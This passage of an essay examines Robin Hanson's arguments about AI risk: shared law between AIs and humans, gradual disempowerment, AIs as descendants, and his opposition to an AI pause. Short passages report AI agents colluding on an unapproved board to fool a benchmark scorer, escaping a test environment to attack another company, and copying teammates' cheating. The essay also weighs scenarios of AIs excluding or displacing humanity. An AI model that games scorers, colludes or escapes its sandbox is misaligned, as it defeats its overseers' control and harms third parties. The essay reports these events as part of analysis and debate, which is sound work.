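Hanson also doubted that so large a system would be free of internal conflict, which the last assumption on his list requires. Humans have law and property because their interests diverge, and he complained that people who tell AI doom stories assume an AI would not have this problem. Shapira replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that a superintelligence would be far more capable than it would need to be to coordinate itself.

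An incident from July 2026 gives Shapira some support. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark. Faisal recounts that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and that OpenAI agents in the benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents evidently had little trouble cooperating to break the rules. But they had the same task and no obvious source of conflict, whereas Hanson expects conflict when the parts of a system have different goals.

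### Laws that leave humans out

The weakest premise is that AIs would share our laws. They might need rules among themselves without needing to include us. Yudkowsky has argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and exclude humanity, because humans couldn't reason reliably about their code and so couldn't join their agreements.

As a historical parallel, a commenter on the post that prompted Shapira's essay wrote that European powers fought one another constantly, yet divided much of Africa among themselves more or less peacefully. An American nation would have been disastrously wrong to expect European law to protect it just because Europeans needed that law to keep the peace with each other.

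Working people also have reasons to spare retirees that AIs would not share. Retirees are their parents, and most workers expect to retire themselves. Hanson could reply (this is a reconstruction) that the law also protects foreign investors, even though few people love foreign investors or expect to become one. But that protection is less dependable, because people can see a clearly defined group lose its property without fearing for their own. When Mexico's government expropriated foreign oil companies in 1938, for example, Mexicans had little reason to fear that their own houses would be next.

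Hanson's best answer is that the line between humans and AIs might not be so clear. Asked by one of the hosts whether a single AI or a war between humans and robots was more likely, he considered the war far more likely. But he added that people can also divide by age, sex, profession, ethnicity and much else. Inside a firm, engineers may oppose marketers. A future conflict could set verbal thinkers against spatial thinkers, with humans and AIs on both sides. Any division is also unstable, since a new coalition can always break it up. The host objected that robots competing for the same resources would be an unusually easy enemy to unite against.

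In the comments on his post, someone who appears to be Hanson added that AIs, unlike European colonizers, would start out inside human society, each serving a particular person or organization. The other commenter answered with an imaginary island, Atlantis, that hires European workers but forbids its own people to learn European science. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run the whole economy, and having started as servants would hardly stop them from taking over.

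The retiree argument could be extended into a further reply, though Hanson did not make it in this form. AIs would differ greatly in ability, so older and weaker ones would have reason to fear a rule that let the strong rob the weak. They might then defend human property to protect their own. This would work only if they saw themselves as the next victims, and a rule that allowed robbing only humans might not frighten them.

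The number of different kinds of AI also matters. A million agents built from three or four models might have very similar goals, but Hanson's argument depends on there being parties whose interests conflict.

Hanson's argument depends on AIs treating a rule-breaker as a threat. In Vaid's experiments, which involved 20,111 agents and six leading models, agents that saw a teammate break the rules tended to copy it. Of the agents that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% of those that saw an AI reviewer reject it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These agents had no property to lose, though, so the experiments don't directly test Hanson's argument.

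### Losing influence without a revolt

Hanson told the hosts that economics doesn't ensure "that nobody will ever kill you", and listed murder, war and revolution among the familiar ways to die. Ordinary economic forces could also displace humans, as they did horses when cars arrived. The number of horses fell sharply and later partly recovered, and most horses are now pets.

The horse comparison doesn't fit well with the retiree argument. Horses owned nothing, so once their work lost its value, their survival depended on whether somebody wanted to keep them. Retirees can live on what they own. Hanson's hopeful scenario therefore depends on people owning enough to live on before AIs take their jobs, and billions of people have little or no savings. He has proposed insurance that would pay out if machines took most jobs, which would help those who bought it in time.

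Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a less visible danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs take over these roles one by one, institutions will have less and less reason to do what people want. People's loss of influence in one area can speed up its loss in another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape laws. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if no AI ever rebelled.

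This is a serious problem for the retiree argument because retirees have votes as well as savings, and politicians court them. Without that influence, humans could keep legal title to everything they own while new taxes reduced its value, or while AIs bid up the price of land and energy beyond what people could afford.

Hanson accepted part of this, telling the hosts that if AIs displace us, it may be because they beat us "fair and square" in the contests in which people already compete. His best economic defense can be reconstructed from his forecast of very fast growth: a small share of an enormous economy can still be a fortune. If humanity's share of wealth fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, people would on average be ten times richer. This answers the fear of poverty, at least for people who own something, but it gives them no control over whether the law keeps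 protecting their property.

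## AIs as descendants, and the case against a pause

Shared law might protect people's lives and savings, but it would not keep people in charge, and Hanson never claimed it would. On Bankless he treated losing control of the future as something that happens to every generation. He thought people should judge AIs with different values much as they would judge their own distant descendants.

### An argument from history

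Hanson told the Bankless hosts that our ancestors from 10,000 or 100,000 years ago might not be proud to see us in their place. Within the last thousand years, people have given up much of what their ancestors valued, including religion, patriotism and clan loyalty. Each generation tried to pass on its culture, but its children drifted away from it. Hanson expects the drift to go further once people can redesign themselves or build artificial minds, because the range of possible minds is vast and somebody will explore a lot of it. He counts all those minds as descendants, so in his view, if AIs with strange values are frightening, the human future was already frightening.

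He set out his premises more exactly that month in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Humans are very culturally plastic, so they can think and behave in widely different ways depending on where they grow up. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He thought that pace would probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, changes that now take a thousand years would take twenty. People would then live alongside more powerful successors who did not share their values.

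The argument depends heavily on the speedup, because without it, anyone who would object to their descendants' values would die long before those descendants appeared. The speedup is also the least certain premise, since nobody has seen an economy change that fast.

Side by side, the four differences between Yudkowsky's future and the one Hanson expects look like this:

| | Yudkowsky's scenario | Hanson's default future |
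|---|---|---|
| Speed | Very fast | Uncertain, possibly much faster than people expect |
| Number of agents | One | Millions or billions |
| Distance of values from ours | As large as possible | Substantial, but not extreme |
| Property rights | The AI ignores them | Change is mostly peaceful and lawful |

A commenter on the blog post noted that Hanson had not clearly presented one seemingly important difference, which is that all humans die in Yudkowsky's version. Hanson could reply that extinction results from the other differences and so doesn't need a separate entry. But extinction is the main question for most people, and someone can accept grandchildren with a different religion without accepting being killed by them. Leaving it out makes the two futures look more alike than they are.

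Hanson accepted that AIs may displace humans, and said he wanted to be "fully honest about the costs" of allowing such change. He said the main cost is "literally alienation", because people already live in a world that doesn't suit their nature, and they feel it. He expects this to get worse until people can alter themselves to fit their surroundings, which would make them even stranger to us. He also expects competition, possibly war, and descendants who take apart other worlds and sometimes leave ugly waste behind.

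### What AIs would inherit

Hoffman thought the comparison with children overlooked that each human generation starts from the one before it, however much people change. An AI has no evolutionary history connecting it to us, so he expected it to lack our values and our way of seeing the world, and to be "completely rogue" from the start.

Hanson replied that our AIs will resemble us more than anything an alien civilization might build, because we don't pick them at random from all possible algorithms. Developers base language models on people, and over the next few decades firms will try to profit by giving AIs jobs that humans used to do. An AI lawyer will have to talk to clients somewhat like a human lawyer. Hanson also doubted that biological descent guarantees much similarity, asking "how really close are your kids anyway?" In his view, people resemble their neighbors mostly because they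 grew up in the same culture.

One of the hosts took this to mean that all life has something in common, and that humans and AIs could therefore coexist. Hanson corrected him. AIs start out similar to us because they inherit traits from us, but he said there was no limit on how different our descendants could become, and that the traits all intelligent creatures share "might be fewer than would comfort you".

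Hanson's reply is a good argument against the idea that an AI's mind would have nothing to do with ours, but it is less convincing about values. An AI lawyer can talk like a human lawyer without caring what happens to its clients. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined Hanson's views in a January 2024 essay, thinks Hanson moves too quickly from assuming that AIs will fit into the human economy to concluding that their values will resemble ours.

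Most people who responded to Hanson's Overcoming Bias post said they feared unaligned AIs far more than unaligned humans, because future humans would still share more of what we value. Hanson added a note to the post complaining that they couldn't explain much about why. An obvious explanation is that nearly all humans feel pain, form friendships and become attached to some of their children, even though their cultures vary enormously. Hanson himself told the hosts that anthropologists have found some rough human universals. An AI that learned about these feelings from text might describe them perfectly without having any of them.

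His follow-up question is harder to dismiss. Anyone who thinks AIs are much more dangerous than human descendants must also think those descendants would be much less likely to kill older generations, even if culture changed at fifty times today's rate. "Ask yourself how sure you are of that," he wrote. There have been many massacres in history, though no generation has killed off all its parents.

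### The charge of "othering"

In his Quillette essay, Hanson accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. Most people now say they disapprove of othering humans, and even animals, but he thought othering AIs was gaining "anxious respectability". He attributed this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, which grows when people know little about what future AIs will be like.

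Hanson said that groups present a united front when they expect a fight, and refuse to trade or negotiate with the outsider. In the last few centuries, people have usually done better by bringing their enemies into a shared economy. He also worried that fear could cause the conflict people were afraid of. If humans enslaved AIs that could resent it, the AIs might revolt with great loss of life. He thought owners would lose little by freeing their AIs, because AIs are so easy to copy that competition would keep their wages close to subsistence.

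In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the accusation, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a future with almost nothing of value in it. Hanson thinks both expectations are false, so he attributes the extra fear to favoritism toward our own group.

Carlsmith agrees that the fear of AI is a fear of something different and uncontrolled, and that people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for deadly ones. He also shares Hanson's discomfort with trying to control what future minds will value. But he rejects the claim that the fear is prejudice against silicon, since Yudkowsky and others who expect doom are generally willing to care about AIs' welfare. He also argues that some differences do justify fear, and that "liberal tolerance has never been a blank check."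 He gives the example of a man called Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder. Trying to stop Bob from gaining power isn't bigotry.

Carlsmith finds Hanson's argument about future humans more interesting. If Hanson is right, and human values would drift even without AI until our descendants cared only about something worthless, such as making as many paperclips as possible, then anyone who wants the future to be good has a reason to steer human values too, but no reason to worry less about AI.

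Hanson likes to ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. We are, but Carlsmith points out that almost any creature is glad that nobody replaced it with a different one. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be just as grateful that we had left them alone. Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood how things had turned out. Aristotle defended slavery, but a good enough argument might have persuaded him that he was wrong, in which case abolishing slavery was an improvement by his own standards.

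Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks values changed mainly through competition, accident and new technology, with little help from reasoning. He seems to be asking people to accept descendants whose values would horrify them even after careful thought. Carlsmith suspects Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. If so, the problem is smaller, but Hanson's claim about how far values drift is also weaker.

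Hanson's best defense is that control is dangerous too, since the people who exercise it may be wrong. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but he distinguishes influencing who comes into existence from brainwashing people who already exist. He imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that would create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone who diverts it toward a button that creates Bill, who has a conscience, hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Steering the future also doesn't require fixing today's values forever, since it can leave room for changes we would approve of on reflection.

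A commenter thought Carlsmith had missed another part of Hanson's complaint, that people who see AIs as alien also imagine them as a single bloc. The commenter wrote that smart people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but they don't see themselves as a group and have no reason to try. Someone else replied that if none of the AIs were aligned, the result for humans might be much the same whether or not the AIs were united.

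In four decades around futurists, Hanson has watched audiences turn from vague optimism to deep discomfort when someone describes a distant future in plausible detail. If people react this way to almost any detailed future, their alarm about AI is weak evidence about AI in particular. The fear could still be justified, just as some snakes are venomous even if evolution explains why people fear them. Hanson's explanation of the fear doesn't address whether training can give a system the goals its makers want.

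The explanation also fits some people badly. One commenter on Overcoming Bias wrote that he and many of his friends, like Yudkowsky, generally welcome new technology, except superhuman AI. And Hanson told the Bankless hosts that people became most frightened when AIs became most humanlike, which is odd if they mainly fear difference. A better explanation, from his blog post, is that language models made a future full of powerful AIs seem real.

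### Why Hanson would refuse even an enforceable pause

The hosts asked Hanson about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter's signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hanson said researchers would know little more after six months. He thought the main purpose of the pause must be to give governments time to extend it by law.

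Hanson expected such a law to last, because of what happened to nuclear power. In his account, the world turned against it around 1970, and regulators let safety requirements rise until they used up any cost advantage, so nuclear power could never become cheaper than the alternatives. People accepted this because no amount of safety made the fear go away. He thought the guarantees people want from AI would be impossible for decades, and that even then people would worry that AIs might be different and outcompete them. He saw the letter as a vote on whether to allow major technological change at all. He could understand why comfortable people would vote no, but he wanted to continue.

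Nuclear power does show that caution can become permanent without anyone proving it justified. But countries chose differently, and France went on to build enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. Also, after a reactor accident, the survivors can change the rules, whereas Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure of a superintelligence to leave no survivors. Hanson has to answer that such a failure is very unlikely, so his case against a pause depends on his low estimate for foom. Someone who shares Shapira's 50% estimate of doom could accept everything Hanson says about nuclear power and still want to stop AI development.

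Hanson also doubted that a global ban would work. The basic software was already public, and a ban on projects costing more than a billion dollars would leave many cheaper ones. If only some countries paused, the main effect would be to take away America's lead. One of the hosts then asked whether he would support a global pause if it could be enforced, and he said no.

Hanson worried about where worldwide agreement leads. He argued that over the last half century, the elites in each field have come to talk mainly to one another across borders, and most countries adopt whatever they agree on. His examples were COVID, nuclear energy and medical ethics. People like this arrangement because it seems to reduce war and offers a way to deal with problems such as global warming and overfishing. But Hanson expected a world that decides everything together to reject one unsettling technology after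 another, possibly for thousands of years. Eventually it would have to forbid colonies around other stars, because it couldn't control the colonists and their descendants might return to challenge it. Such a civilization would stay quiet and eventually disappear without having changed much beyond its home.

Hanson's two objections are in some tension, because a technology too widespread to ban is unlikely to be one that humanity suppresses for millennia. He could reply that control will tighten gradually, with each refusal making the next one easier, but then his argument depends heavily on whether people can refuse a technology once without continuing to refuse it. Societies have sometimes reversed bans, as when the United States ended Prohibition after thirteen years.

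The world has moved closer to the kind of international agreement on AI that Hanson feared. On November 30, 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*.

Hanson's work on aliens explains why he cares so much about whether humanity stays quiet or expands into space. Grabby civilizations keep expanding until they meet one another, so they fill most of the universe even if they are rare. He thinks they must exist because humanity appeared surprisingly early. The average planet lasts about 5 trillion years, a thousand times longer than Earth. If advanced life has to pass six unlikely steps, it is about a billion billion times more likely to appear late on a long-lived planet than when we did. Hanson explains our early arrival by proposing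 that grabby civilizations will soon take all the available space, which prevents later ones from evolving. He estimates that there is about one per million galaxies and our descendants could meet one in roughly a billion years. If humanity stays home, other civilizations will take the space it could have settled. But a pause of even a century would make almost no difference on that timescale, so the aliens matter to his argument only if a pause is likely to become permanent.

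### How he puts it in 2026

Hanson returned to the subject in an interview with Geoff Nielson, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. The interview is undated, but Hanson says that *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about computer emulations of human brains, is ten years old, which suggests 2026. The title overstates his view, since he told Nielson that it would be "pretty bad" if AIs killed off humanity.

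Hanson now says that AIs are literally our descendants, in Darwin's sense. A descendant is something in the future that shares features with you because you caused it to have them. Darwin didn't know about DNA, and humans have long passed on features through culture as well as genes, so Hanson sees AI as another way to pass them on. He thinks people who worry about AI picture an alien fleet on its way to Earth. Evolution made us wary of rivals who live alongside us, even if they are our cousins, but indulgent toward descendants, even if they are very different. He argues that AIs can't be rivals yet, and that if they ever are, it will be because we made them.

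Even if AIs count as descendants under Darwin's theory, the theory can't show that anyone should welcome them, so this point settles less than Hanson suggests. AIs could also be both descendants and rivals. Hanson himself warned in a 2023 post that rapid change could bring people into conflict with more powerful descendants during their own lifetimes.

His other worries in the Info-Tech interview complicate his position. He thinks a single global culture has replaced the many small ones that used to compete, so harmful habits no longer die out. He cites falling birth rates as the clearest sign. If nothing changes, he expects modern civilization to decline and fast-growing, insular groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews to replace it, perhaps discarding democracy, gender equality and open inquiry. On the podcast The Trajectory, he also said he expected a more adaptive successor to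 replace the present world order.

Hanson told Nielson that people should be sad if this happens, and should want the future to inherit from them. But many people who fear AI want that too. He could reply that AIs trained on modern culture would preserve more of it than the Amish would. That may be true, but it depends on what the AIs value, and calling them descendants doesn't tell us what they value.

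He still opposes new AI regulation. He thinks regulation works best when it responds to specific harms that keep happening, such as car crashes, and said of AI that "not much is going wrong at all". That understates the problems in a year when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company. His biggest worry is a world system competent enough to enforce strict rules and prevent further growth.

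By late 2026 a related view had become known as "AI successionism." The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox, which describes successionists as people who consider AI "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Hanson fits this description only partly, since he hopes humans will keep their property and live on. Torres thinks the label draws attention away from a larger group who reject AI successors but want transformed versions of themselves to replace ordinary humans.

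Critics within AI safety also include Dan Hendrycks (2026), who warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Hanson's case doesn't depend on utilitarianism. He mostly predicts that more capable successors will take over, as farmers replaced foragers, and advises people to join the new world as best they can.

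In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a similar attitude in an employee of a large AI laboratory, who told her that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome but he saw no other option. Hanson, by contrast, thinks humanity may well be able to stop the change and hopes it won't.
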